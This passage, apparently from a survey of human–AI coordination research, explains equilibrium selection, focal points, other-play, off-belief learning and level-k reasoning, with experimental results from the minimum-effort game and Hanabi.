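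This conflict can't arise in a two-by-two game with a shared reward. If the better equilibrium is worth u, the worse one v, and the two mismatched outcomes w and z, the products are (u − w)(u − z) and (v − w)(v − z). Since u is greater than v, and v is at least as large as w and z, the first product is always larger. The hunters face the conflict only because a mismatch leaves one of them hungry while the other eats hare.

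With more actions, shared rewards no longer rule out the problem. In the two-signal game, a robot that considers both conventions equally likely does best to bring the tray, even though either convention would earn more if both players used it. Harsanyi and Selten's full theory requires that renaming the actions not change the solution, so it can't select either convention if the two differ only in name. That leaves the same outcome, the equilibrium in which the robot brings the tray.

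### When groups miss the best equilibrium

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested whether people choose the best equilibrium when one exists and everybody can see it. In their minimum-effort game, each member of a group privately picks an effort level from 1 to 7. Everyone benefits from the lowest effort in the group but pays for their own. The payoff in dollars was

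0.60 + 0.20 · (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 · (own effort).

Each group member earns $1.30 if all choose an effort of 7, and $0.70 if all choose 1. Someone who chooses 7 when another member chooses 1 earns only $0.10. All seven outcomes in which everyone chooses the same effort are equilibria, and everyone ranks them in the same order.

The experiment had 107 participants in seven groups of 14 to 16, who played ten rounds and learned their group's lowest effort after each. In the first round, 31 percent chose an effort of 7 and only two people chose 1, but no group had a minimum above 4. From the fourth round on, the minimum was 1 in every group, and in the tenth round 72 percent of participants chose 1.

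The payoffs make the best equilibrium very fragile. Raising one's effort by a step costs $0.10 and brings $0.20 if everyone else is already at least that high, so it pays only if the chance of that is above one half. In a group of 15, if the other 14 players choose independently, each would have to be about 95 percent likely to choose the higher level. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, attributes the pattern to strategic uncertainty, or not knowing what the other players will do. Traditional refinements of equilibrium don't explain the pattern, but ideas from evolutionary biology about which behaviour is stable in a population match it closely.

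However, the experiment is weaker evidence about assistance games than it first appears, because its players don't share one reward. They agree about which equilibrium is best, but a person whose effort is wasted bears the cost alone. If each of the 15 players instead earned the group's average payoff, one player's extra step of effort would cost each of them less than a cent. The step would be worth taking if there were more than a 1 in 30 chance that everyone else's effort was at least that high. When Van Huyck and colleagues made effort free, which gave everyone the same payoff, most people chose 7. Most pairs who stayed together over several rounds also reached the best equilibrium, even though effort cost them money.

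Goeree and Holt varied the cost of effort in games with two and three players. As long as an extra unit of effort costs less than the benefit of raising the group's minimum effort by one unit, the equilibria and the best one among them stay the same, so payoff dominance predicts no change in behaviour. But people chose lower efforts when effort cost more. Risk dominance predicts this for pairs, because if a partner is equally likely to choose either of two efforts, the higher one is the better response only when the cost is less than half the benefit.

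Later experimenters looked for ways to keep effort high in large groups. Groups that start small and grow slowly can sustain high effort, but only if newcomers can see what earlier members did, as Lewis's emphasis on known precedent would suggest. Chen and Chen reported in 2011 that an online chat that strengthened people's sense of belonging to a group also helped, but a later attempt to replicate this failed.

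### Reasoning as a team

Even when people find the best equilibrium, standard game theory has trouble explaining why. Suppose two players earn 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and 0 otherwise. Nearly everyone would choose High. But if players consider only how best to respond to their partner's choice, each player's answer depends on the partner, who faces the same problem. A player who expects the partner to choose Low should also choose Low.

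The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach proposed that people sometimes ask what "we" should do rather than what "I" should do. A player who reasons as a member of a team looks for the best combination of actions and then does their own part in it. This is very close to the coordinator's calculation, except that each player does it separately. If the human reasoned this way, could do the computation, and believed that the robot was reasoning the same way, she would follow the planner's policy because it is her part of the best plan.

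In the two-signal game, team reasoning rules out the uninformative equilibria but leaves two equally good plans. Bacharach and Sugden therefore include the players' descriptions of their options in the reasoning. Suppose there are three fruits, a strawberry, a banana and a blueberry, and three buttons, red, yellow and blue. "Press the button that matches the fruit" describes exactly one of the six possible conventions, while "never press the matching button" describes two, so players who both followed it could still disagree. A team that thinks in terms of colours should therefore prefer matching. With only the strawberry and the blueberry, this argument fails, because "press the other colour" also describes exactly one convention. People would surely still press the matching colour, but because matching is the more obvious rule.

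Cognitive hierarchy theory competes with team reasoning as an explanation of focal points. It supposes that some people pick whatever first comes to mind, others choose the best response to those people, and others respond to a mixture of both. In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) found strong support for team reasoning in one of two experiments and support for cognitive hierarchy theory in the other. They concluded that how people reason depends on the context of the decision. A designer therefore can't safely assume that everyone who uses the robot will rely on team reasoning.

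### Labels that the planner leaves out

People with shared interests reach a good equilibrium fairly reliably when one outcome is clearly best, the group is small and a failed attempt does little harm. When several outcomes tie, people rely on labels, which work less well if the players' payoffs are even slightly unequal. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, had pairs choose between X and Y. When a match on either letter paid both players $5, 76 percent chose X, which implies that random pairs would match 64 percent of the time. When a match on X paid one player $5.10 and the other $5, and a match on Y reversed those payoffs, the expected match rate fell to 38 percent, below the 50 percent that tossing coins would give.

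An assistance game has no such conflict, since both players receive the same reward. If one convention were worth slightly more than another and both players noticed, the difference would help them coordinate, because payoff dominance would select the better one. But the game is only a model of the person. If she has to stretch for the red button and the designer left that effort out of the reward, she and the robot are comparing different payoffs.

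The labels are usually missing from the model too. A planner can call the two buttons action 1 and action 2 without changing any value of J. Even if the world state included the colours, the two conventions would still tie as long as the reward didn't depend on them. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) observes that focal points come from labels with a meaning in some prior shared context, and studies how agents can coordinate without such labels. A language model that receives the game as text does at least get the labels.

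Even a designer who wants to include labels has to find out which ones matter. Experimenters who use several methods to measure what stands out to participants find that it is hard to predict.

### A norm as a prior over equilibria

One way to put such knowledge into a robot is to give it a probability for each equilibrium before the interaction starts. *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play* (Bansal, Xu and colleagues, 2020) does this for two simulated robot arms that share a table. Each arm has to move its own block to its own destination, and one of the arms stands for, or is controlled by, a person. Each player's cost is the time they themselves take, and a collision gives both an infinite cost, so this is not a common-payoff game. In one typical equilibrium the first arm goes ahead while the second waits, and in another the second goes ahead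 while the first waits. If each player picks the equilibrium that favours them, they collide.

The robot samples seven movements for each arm, adds the option of staying still, simulates all 64 combinations and finds the equilibria among them. It discards any that are worse for both players and weights the rest by a norm:

p_n(a) ∝ exp(−λ · min_i c_i(a))

Here a is an equilibrium, c_i(a) is player i's cost, and λ sets the norm's strength. The norm gives the most weight to the equilibrium with the lowest cost for either player, so the player with the shortest clear path goes first. The robot multiplies this weight by a second one, which it updates during the task as it estimates from the person's movements whether they tend to favour themselves or give way.

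The formula would not help in the two-signal game. If both players have the same cost, min_i c_i(a) is that shared cost, so the norm ranks equilibria by their value to the team. Equally good conventions get equal probability, as they do under payoff dominance. A useful norm for that game would have to depend on the colours of the buttons.

In 30 trials with simulated humans, the robot that combined the norm with online inference had less than half as many collisions as the best alternative. The simulated humans followed the same planning rules as the robots used for comparison, so their behaviour was relatively easy to anticipate. Bansal and colleagues then ran a pilot in which six people each played six trials with each of three robots. A defensive robot that avoided the person's possible paths was the slowest, as expected. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the norm-based robot triggered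 the most safety stops, more than a selfish robot that always planned for the equilibrium that suited it best. The sample was too small for significance tests, and nobody played with a robot that used the norm alone, so the pilot can't separate the effect of the norm from that of the online inference. Stops declined over the trials with the defensive and selfish robots, but rose and then levelled off with the norm-based one. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the two robots with fixed behaviour, but found it harder to adapt to one whose behaviour kept changing.

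## Can a robot choose a policy that needs no shared convention?

People use labels and precedent to settle on a convention, but a planner's model usually contains neither. A designer who can't predict which convention a partner will use could look for a policy that works without one, such as always bringing the tray in the two-signal game. Hu and colleagues formalized this idea as zero-shot coordination, in which agents from separate training runs must work together the first time they meet, with no time to adapt.

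### Agreeing on a method

In the formal problem, several designers each build an agent. They know their agents will have to cooperate, but not in which game. They can't agree on policies beforehand, only on a *learning rule*, a function that maps a game to a joint policy. Each designer runs the rule separately and keeps one player's policy from the result, and these policies then play together once. Hu and colleagues ask which rule the designers should all adopt. Their example is self-driving cars from different companies, which meet in unfamiliar traffic every day. Self-play is one possible rule, but separate runs can settle on incompatible conventions.

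Zero-shot coordination requires only that the partner's policy come from the same learning rule, which is less than the coordinator's solution requires. Car makers could plausibly meet that condition. A person has not run a learning rule, so she meets it only if her way of reasoning leads to a compatible policy. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) present the separate training runs as representing people who think a problem through independently, and the common rule as representing their similar ways of thinking.

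### Relabelling a game

Designers who can't talk to each other may not even use the same names for things. One may number the buttons 1 and 2 from the left, the other from the right. A *symmetry* of a game is a relabelling φ of its states, actions and observations that leaves the game as it was:

P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a) and R(φ(s), φ(a)) = R(s, a)

Here P gives the probability of the next state s′, and R gives the reward. The probabilities of the players' observations have to satisfy the same condition. Φ is the set of all symmetries. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a robot walks to a goal in the middle of a room. Mirroring the room from left to right changes nothing, as long as the actions "left" and "right" are also swapped.

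A symmetry also turns one policy into another. If π takes action a after some history, φ(π) takes the relabelled action after the relabelled history, with the same probability. In the two-signal game, Φ has four members: leave everything alone, swap the buttons, swap the items, or swap both. Swapping only the buttons or only the items turns the red-for-A convention into red-for-B, while swapping both leaves it unchanged. The policy of always bringing the tray stays the same under all four.

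### The other-play objective

Self-play maximizes J(π¹, π²), where π¹ and π² are the two players' halves of the joint policy π. Hu and colleagues propose a learning rule called *other-play*, which replaces the partner with a randomly relabelled version of the partner:

max over π of J_OP(π), where J_OP(π) = E_φ J(π¹, φ(π²))

The expectation gives every φ in Φ the same probability. A convention scores well only if it survives having one player's labels shuffled.

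The objective treats only the partner as shuffled, but its value is the same as if both players shuffled their labels independently. To prove this, start from the fact that relabelling both players in the same way can't change their reward. For every ψ in Φ, therefore, J(π¹, φ(π²)) = J(ψ(π¹), ψφ(π²)), where ψφ means φ followed by ψ. Averaging over ψ gives

J_OP(π) = E_ψ E_φ J(ψ(π¹), ψφ(π²)).

Now hold ψ fixed and let φ run through Φ. Because every relabelling can be undone, ψφ also runs through Φ and reaches each member exactly once. A uniform draw of φ thus makes ψφ a uniform draw as well, whatever ψ is. Writing φ′ for ψφ,

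J_OP(π) = E_ψ E_φ′ J(ψ(π¹), φ′(π²)).

On the right, each player independently picks a random relabelling and plays that version of the policy. Two designers without common labels are in the same position, because if their rule produces π, it is equally likely to produce any relabelling of π. J_OP(π) is therefore the reward they should expect when their agents meet. Hu and colleagues conclude that a designer whose partner uses other-play can't do better with another rule, and that no other agreement between designers earns more. Their argument relies on the objective having only one best policy, apart from relabellings of it.

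Other-play needs little change to existing training methods. At the start of each practice game, each agent receives its own random relabelling of the same game, and training otherwise proceeds as in self-play. But the designer has to supply Φ, the set of relabellings that leave the game's structure unchanged.

### Levers and buttons

In the lever game, two strangers each pull one of ten levers. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9, but only if both players pull the same one. The game's symmetries are all the reorderings of the nine equal levers that leave the tenth in place.

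A self-play agent chooses one of the nine levers worth 1 and earns 1 with its own copy. Once the partner's labels are shuffled, the two match with probability 1/9, so the policy has an other-play value of about 0.11. The tenth lever keeps its value of 0.9, so other-play picks it, and would still pick it if it were worth only 0.12. Hu and colleagues trained agents from 30 random starting points under each rule. The other-play agents coordinated on the 0.9 lever, while self-play agents from different runs failed to coordinate with each other.

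Choosing the tenth lever earns a reward only if the partner also chooses it. Self-play never selects that lever, so an other-play agent earns nothing when paired with a self-play agent. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an agent trained to do well with a population of self-play agents would pull one of the other nine levers at random.

In the two-signal game, either convention earns 1 under two of the four relabellings and 0 under the other two, an average of 0.5. The tray earns 0.6 under all of them, so other-play selects the tray over signalling. Unlike the tenth lever, the tray doesn't require the partner to reason in any particular way. But it earns 0.4 less than the optimum, and the robot never learns what the human wants.

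### Other-play in Hanabi

The first large test used Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other limited hints. They build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, for a maximum score of 25. They lose a life whenever they play a card out of order, and the game ends if they lose all three. Since the five colours are interchangeable, Hu and colleagues used all 120 permutations of them as Φ.

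Hu and colleagues started from the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a leading self-play method at the time, and trained 12 agents for each of four versions. Some versions added other-play, and some added an auxiliary task in which the agent learns to predict whether a card is playable. The 12 agents differed in network design and random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a training run. Hu and colleagues tested the agents in cross-play, where agents from separate training runs play together.

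| Training method | Average score in self-play | Average score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Self-play scores barely differ, so they do not reveal the failure in cross-play. One SAD agent hinted a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while a SAD agent from another run took that hint as an instruction to play the second card. Other-play removes codes that depend on a particular colour, but one other-play agent used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card. That code survives because swapping the colours does not change it.

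The table also shows that the auxiliary task, which has nothing to do with symmetry, helped more than other-play did. With the worst agent in each group excluded, the auxiliary task alone scored 21.09 and the two together scored 22.49, so adding other-play raised the score by only 1.4 points.

Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, later added other-play to three self-play algorithms and trained ten agents per method. Average cross-play scores fell with all three algorithms, from 14.12 to 11.35 for SAD. Their SAD agents without other-play scored far above the 2.52 that Hu and colleagues reported for theirs, whose network designs varied. Cross-play scores evidently depend a great deal on details of the training set-up, and neither experiment isolates which details matter.

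Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 board game club members who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each person played one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot. The order varied, and the players had no information about either bot. Two people played each deck, one with each bot, so neither bot benefited from easier cards.

| Bot | Average score with people | Games ended by losing all lives |
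|---|---|---|
| Other-play with auxiliary task | 15.75 | 45% |
| Self-play | 9.15 | 85% |

The other-play bot scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. Both bots' averages are inflated because players kept their points after losing their last life. The self-play bot was a published agent, much better at cross-play than the SAD agents in the first table. It averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in random seed, close to the 22.07 average of the group the other-play bot came from. The gap was only about one point when machines played together, compared with 6.6 points when the bots played with people. Cross-play among closely related agents is a poor measure of how well they would play with a person, though Hu and colleagues consider a high cross-play score necessary for playing well with people.

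### Ties between other-play policies

Treutlein and colleagues examined the assumption that other-play has a single best policy. They first formalized the idea of designers without common labels as the *label-free coordination game*. Each designer receives the same game with randomly chosen labels and applies a learning rule to it. The policies are then translated back into the original labels, and each designer supplies one player. The *label-free coordination problem* is to find the rule that earns the most when every designer uses it.

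Other-play does not always solve this problem. In the counterexample, two players each choose one of two levers, twice. They earn 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, and after the first round each sees what the other chose. Without labels, they can only choose at random in the first round, for an average of 0. If they happen to match, they have a shared precedent and can use it in two ways:

- Under the *repeat* policy, both pull the same lever again.
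- Under the *switch* policy, both move to the other lever.

After a mismatch, both choose at random again. Two repeaters match in the first round half the time, and when they do, they always match in the second, so they average 0.5 over the two rounds. Two switchers do equally well, and no policy has a higher other-play value. But when a repeater and a switcher match in the first round, they never match in the second, so they average −0.5 over the two rounds. If a learning rule produces each policy half the time, its agents average 0 in cross-play.

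Relabelling the levers can't turn a repeater into a switcher, because it changes the names in both rounds at once, and "pull the same lever again" means the same thing under either set of names. Other-play therefore never trains a repeater to cope with a switcher. When Treutlein and colleagues ran experiments, some runs learned to repeat and others to switch. The researchers suggest that the same problem may explain part of the gap of more than eight points between self-play and cross-play for SAD with other-play in Hanabi.

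Their fix is *other-play with tie-breaking*. Each designer trains several policies with other-play, scores them with a function that all the designers share, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The function must not depend on labels and must never give incompatible policies the same top score. In the experiments, it was a neural network with random weights, which all the designers generated from the same seed. Choosing among up to 32 policies brought cross-play close to the theoretical optimum, and the method is provably optimal for the label-free coordination problem.

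Treutlein and colleagues regard this success as evidence that the problem itself is flawed. Designers who agree on a random network have agreed on an arbitrary convention, and zero-shot coordination was supposed to work without one. Some tie-breakers are less arbitrary. For example, a preference for simple policies would favour repeating, and people might well share that preference.

In other games, every policy that is optimal under other-play relies on an arbitrary choice. Treutlein and colleagues add a third round to the lever game, in which only the first player has a task. The task doesn't affect the earlier rounds, but it makes the players distinguishable. The optimal other-play policies now use that difference to have one particular player change levers after a mismatch while the other stays, though the game provides no reason to pick either player. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer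 both players to choose at random, but that yields less reward when the designers share a tie-breaker, so no optimal solution to the label-free problem has both players randomize.

One proposal is to let designers share high-level ideas for an algorithm but not seeds, parameters or code. Its proponents acknowledge that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, so this version of the problem has no straightforward formal definition. Most experiments test something easier, since they run one program several times with different seeds. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) addresses this gap by evaluating how robust zero-shot methods are to implementation details.

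### Building symmetry into the agent

Other-play trains an agent with shuffled labels and leaves it to learn the right response. A policy is *equivariant* if relabelling its situation relabels its action in the same way, so that φ(π) = π for every φ in Φ. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022) guarantee this property by construction in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Their *symmetrizer* runs the agent's network on every relabelled version of the current situation, translates each output back into the original labels, and averages the results. It works on agents that are already trained.

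Symmetrizing a network has no effect if the network is already equivariant. It raised the cross-play score of the other-play agents from the 2020 Hanabi study from 15.32 to 16.48, so other-play training had not made them fully equivariant. Most of the gap to their self-play score of 23.93 remained. The symmetrizer used only ten of the 120 colour permutations to limit computation, and the number of permutations grows factorially with the number of interchangeable features.

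Equivariance doesn't guarantee good play, since an agent that acts at random is also equivariant. Suppose a robot has been trained on the red-for-A convention in the two-signal game. If its network outputs action probabilities, averaging them over the relabellings makes the robot choose A or B with equal probability and earn 0.5. If the network instead outputs an expected value for each delivery, the averages are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.6 for the tray, so the robot brings the tray. Muglich and colleagues warn that averaging very different behaviours can make an agent nearly random. Plain SAD agents, whose conventions are especially idiosyncratic, improved only from 2.52 to 3.61.

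### Finding symmetries that nobody supplied

For Hanabi, a designer can list the symmetries by reading the rules. In less tidy tasks, the designer may not know them, and some incompatible policies are not relabellings of each other under any symmetry of the game. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) looks for a broader set of transformations. An expected return symmetry relabels actions and observations so that the best self-play policies remain among the best, even if the relabelling changes the game itself. Suppose matching on one action gives a reward of 1 immediately, while matching on another leads to a different state and gives a reward of 1 there. Swapping the two actions changes how the game unfolds, so the swap isn't a symmetry of the game. The two conventions still yield the same total reward and are just as incompatible.

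To find these transformations, each designer first trains several self-play policies, then searches for relabellings that preserve the policies' rewards. The designer then trains a new agent with other-play, using those relabellings. Agents from separate runs of a standard self-play algorithm scored 4.02 in Hanabi cross-play. Other-play with all 120 colour permutations raised this to 8.61, and other-play with 11 learned transformations raised it to 21.64. Many of the incompatible conventions in that experiment evidently had little to do with colour.

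The results in a version of Overcooked were less impressive. Average scores with strangers (cross-play) rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but scores with the agents' own partners (self-play) fell from 162.33 to 27.81. Even after the improvement in cross-play, the new agents still played poorly with strangers.

The method still fails in the two-lever game, because no relabelling of actions and observations turns repeating into switching. With three levers, even ordinary other-play avoids this difficulty. After a match, the two levers that neither player pulled are indistinguishable, so the only lever both players can single out is the one they just pulled. After a mismatch, exactly one lever is unused, and both players can move to it.

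### Keeping agents undecided during training

Another approach, which needs no list of symmetries, is to train with a large *entropy bonus*. Many training methods include this bonus, which rewards an agent for choosing actions randomly so that it continues to explore. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) proves that with a large enough bonus, idealized training reaches the same equivariant joint policy from every starting point. The resulting agents act rather randomly, so the designer then makes each agent always take its most probable action.

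In the two-signal game, a large bonus keeps the human's button presses random, so the robot becomes more likely to deliver the tray than anything else, and after the final step it delivers only the tray.

In Hanabi, the approach nearly eliminated the difference between self-play and cross-play scores. The scores below come from the same standard algorithm with a small and a large bonus.

| Players | Small bonus: self-play | Small bonus: cross-play | Large bonus: self-play | Large bonus: cross-play |
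|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The previous best two-player cross-play score was 24.30, from a more specialized method. A single training parameter therefore achieves much of what earlier researchers had sought from new algorithms. The proof covers less than the experiments because it assumes that the agent stores a separate set of numbers for every possible history, and that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. Forkel and colleagues originally claimed a similar result for ordinary noisy training steps, but withdrew it after finding a mistake in the proof.

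A method can learn the same policy in every run and still learn a poor one. In one test game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. She can send one of two meaningless signals, give up 3 points to show him the animal, or end the game for a reward of 1. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Without a shared code for the signals, the best policy is to show him the animal, which earns 7, and training with a large bonus finds it. If Alice has to give up 8 points instead, showing the animal still earns 2, but the method learns to end the game for 1. During training, Bob guesses too randomly for showing him the animal to be worth 8 points, so Alice never learns to rely on him.

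The two-lever game shows the same weakness. If both players choose at random in both rounds, neither lever looks better than the other, so training does not move them away from this policy. By the theorem, it is then the only policy that training with a large enough bonus can reach. It earns an average of 0, the same as a mixture of repeaters and switchers, and less than the 0.5 that two repeaters earn. The bonus removes the incompatible policies, but it also stops the players from using a lucky match in the first round to match again in the second. In Yokai, another cooperative environment, Forkel and colleagues found that self-play and cross-play scores converged only when the bonus was so large that the agents could hardly learn to play.

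### When the partner does have labels

People can tell the nine equal levers apart by position, just as they can tell the buttons apart by colour. If most people pull the leftmost lever, a robot should pull that one too. The 0.9 lever is the better choice only if people pull it at least 1.11 times as often as any other lever. They might, since the odd one out can be a focal point, but the other-play proof gives no reason to expect it.

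In the two-signal game with a strawberry and a blueberry, other-play treats the colours as arbitrary and settles for the tray, even if 87 percent of people would press red for the strawberry. This protects the robot against partners who use the opposite code, but it also means the robot ignores what most people mean by their signals.

A designer could tell the algorithm that colours matter by leaving some relabellings out of Φ. Suppose Φ includes only relabellings that keep each button matched to the fruit of its colour. This rules out swapping the buttons alone but still allows swapping the buttons and the fruits together. That joint swap leaves both "press the matching colour" and "press the other colour" unchanged, so each convention keeps its full value of 1. The algorithm no longer settles on the tray, but it now faces a tie of the kind that Treutlein and colleagues found, and the designer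 still has to know that people prefer to match. A small penalty for pressing the other colour would break the tie, but the designer would have to include it in the reward.

An agent can also pick up such associations from the way its network represents the task. *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that people without a common language point at what they want, or hold up fingers to show how many. These signals work because the action resembles its meaning, and an algorithm that treats actions as interchangeable symbols discards the resemblance. Ma and colleagues described the features of actions and observations to the agents, then compared network designs on a range of generated coordination tasks. Designs that processed both sets of features together using attention, a mechanism for relating parts of the input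 to one another, were better at zero-shot coordination. The agents learned policies that people could interpret, and coordinated with people without training on human data.

Besides labels, symmetry-based methods also ignore what both agents are attending to during the interaction. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes that other-play and off-belief learning, which trains agents to interpret actions without assuming a convention, both work by suppressing arbitrary conventions. It adds joint attention as a signal, which can remain informative when the game has no symmetry left to exploit. A robot that notices the human looking at the strawberry has some evidence about what she wants before she presses either button.

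## Can reasoning about the partner replace an agreement?

Other-play shuffles labels, so it removes only the conventions that depend on labels. Another approach is to specify how an agent reasons about its partner. If two designers start from the same simple assumption about how a player behaves and reason from it in the same way, their agents should coordinate without having agreed on a code.

### A chain of best responses

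Level-k reasoning begins with a base policy π_0, usually one that picks legal actions at random. Level 1 is a best response to the base policy, level 2 is a best response to level 1, and so on:

π_k = argmax over π of J(π, π_{k−1})

In level-k reasoning, each level responds only to the level directly below it, whereas in cognitive hierarchy theory each level responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. Starting from a random player is meant to keep out arbitrary codes. A random player's actions reveal nothing about what it knows, so a level-1 agent has no code to learn.

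*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Cat and Dog game, which shows how a code can still arise. It is the guessing game from the previous section with slightly different payoffs and two equally likely animals. Alice can signal for free by turning a light on or leaving it off. She can also remove the wall that hides the animal from Bob, which now loses 5 points, or bail out of the game to earn 1. Bob can guess the animal, winning 10 if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or bail out to earn 0.5. Two players who have agreed on a code for the light earn 10. Without a code, they can still earn 5 if Alice removes the wall.

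A random Bob earns about 0.17 on average whatever Alice does, so level-1 Alice bails out for 1. Level-1 Bob faces a random Alice, whose light has nothing to do with the animal, so he bails out unless he can see the animal. Level-2 Alice can therefore earn 5 by removing the wall. But level-2 Bob is trained with an Alice who always bails out. He never gets a turn, so any policy is a best response, just as any reply to the unused green button was optimal in the two-signal game. If he happens to guess "cat" when the light is on and "dog" when it is off, level-3 Alice will learn that code, but in another training run she may learn the opposite one.

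Hu and colleagues tested the cognitive hierarchy version with ten training runs. Level-1 agents bailed out, and higher-level agents used light codes, which earned 10 with some partners and −10 with others. The agents never learned to remove the wall. Removing it can be a poor choice when the partner is drawn from a mixture. If half the partners are random and half are level 1, removing the wall earns less than 0.1 on average, which is less than bailing out earns.

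### Separating the past from the future

A level-1 agent assumes that its partner has acted randomly so far and will continue to do so. The first assumption stops it from treating the partner's past actions as coded signals, but the second stops it from relying on the partner's help. Off-belief learning makes only the first assumption. It interprets past actions as if the random policy π_0 had produced them, and plans as if everyone will follow the new policy π_1 from now on.

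In an assistance game, the robot's belief after a human action becomes

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · π_0(a_H | θ)

This is the coordinator's update with π_0 in place of the prescription. If π_0 chooses at random, the last factor is the same for every θ, so the choice of action does not change the belief. Information guaranteed by the rules of the game still does. In Hanabi, a hint that a card is green proves that it is green, even if a random player gave the hint. Hu and colleagues call such information *grounded*. They use the term *optimal grounded policy* for a policy that makes the best use of this information and infers nothing else from the partner's actions.

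The agent then chooses its action. Let h be everything it has observed, and let Q(h, a) be the expected total reward if the true state is drawn from the belief above, the agent takes action a, and all players follow π_1 afterwards. The new policy is

π_1(a | h) ∝ exp(Q(h, a) / T)

The temperature T controls how random the policy is. When T is close to 0, the agent nearly always takes the action with the highest Q.

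In Cat and Dog, the calculation starts with Bob. If he sees only the light, his belief stays at 1/2, a guess earns 0 on average, and he bails out for 0.5. If he sees the animal, he guesses correctly and earns 10. Alice knows that Bob will play this way, so the light is worth 0.5, bailing out is worth 1, and removing the wall is worth −5 + 10 = 5, and she removes the wall. In the experiment, off-belief agents earned 5 with their own partners and with partners from other runs. Self-play agents earned 10 in about half of the pairings between runs and −10 in the rest.

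Hu and colleagues prove that, for any T above 0, a given π_0 leads to exactly one π_1 in turn-based games of limited length. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. The last player's belief depends only on π_0, which is fixed, so the last player's Q values are fixed too, and the formula turns them into a single policy. The same then holds for each earlier player in turn. In self-play this argument fails at the first step, because the last player's belief depends on what the earlier players have learned to do.

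The theorem does not cover games in which players act at the same time. If two players each choose left or right and score 1 for a match, there are no past actions to interpret, and off-belief learning can settle on either side, just as self-play can. A designer can avoid this by treating one player as moving first, unseen by the other, but the choice of who goes first may change the resulting policy. The policy may also score poorly. In the lever game, the second player would assume that the first had pulled a lever at random and would ignore the one worth 0.9, so the pair would score about 0.11 on average.

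In the two-signal game, off-belief learning leads the robot to bring the tray, as other-play does. Off-belief learning needs only a base policy, not a list of symmetries, and any base policy that ignores private information gives the same result.

### Adding conventions back in Hanabi

Repeating the procedure with π_1 as the new base policy produces a level-2 agent, which assumes that its partner's past actions came from a sensible grounded player. If the partner passes up a move that looks good, for example, the agent infers that the partner probably knows of a reason against it. In self-play, each level earns at least as much as the one before, apart from a small loss that shrinks to zero as T does.

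Conventions reappear at the higher levels, but they arise from the game rather than from chance. A level-1 Hanabi agent hints either a card's colour or its rank first, depending on which is more likely to leave the partner with a card that can safely be played. The order of the hints therefore carries extra information, which level-2 agents learn to use. Level-1 agents knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60 percent of the cards they played. That share fell at higher levels as the agents inferred more from each other's behaviour.

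To approximate a human partner, Hu and colleagues trained Clone Bot to imitate moves from 240,954 two-player games on the website Board Game Arena. The table also includes later results from *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022). In these tests, a team that loses all its lives scores 0.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
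| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |
| Level-k, levels trained in turn | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| Level-k, levels trained together | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| The same, plus a best response to all levels | 23.40 | 23.29 | 16.59 |

The level-1 result estimates what Hanabi players can score without any conventions, and at nearly 21 points it is surprisingly high. Other-play does well in cross-play but loses more than 13 points when paired with Clone Bot. Extra levels of off-belief learning improve scores with Clone Bot, but not with every partner. Between levels 2 and 4, off-belief agents' scores fell from 15.99 to 14.46 with an other-play agent that signals mostly by rank, but rose from 18.74 to 21.78 with one that signals mostly by colour.

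### Why level-k failed and then worked

According to Cui and colleagues, the 2020 other-play study tried level-k reasoning in Hanabi without success. That study trained the levels one at a time, freezing each before starting the next. Cui and colleagues repeated this with five levels, training each for 24 hours. The level-5 agents averaged 22.77 points with the level-4 agents they had trained with, but only 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. They lost all their lives in 0.4 percent of games with the familiar partners and in about 20 percent with the unfamiliar ones. Each level had learned the quirks of one frozen partner and developed its own, which the next level then learned.

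The remedy was to train all five levels at the same time. Each level periodically received an updated copy of the level below, so its partner kept changing. The average score with level-4 agents from other runs rose to 23.16, close to the 23.47 with those from the same run, and the share of games lost by running out of lives fell to 0.6 percent.

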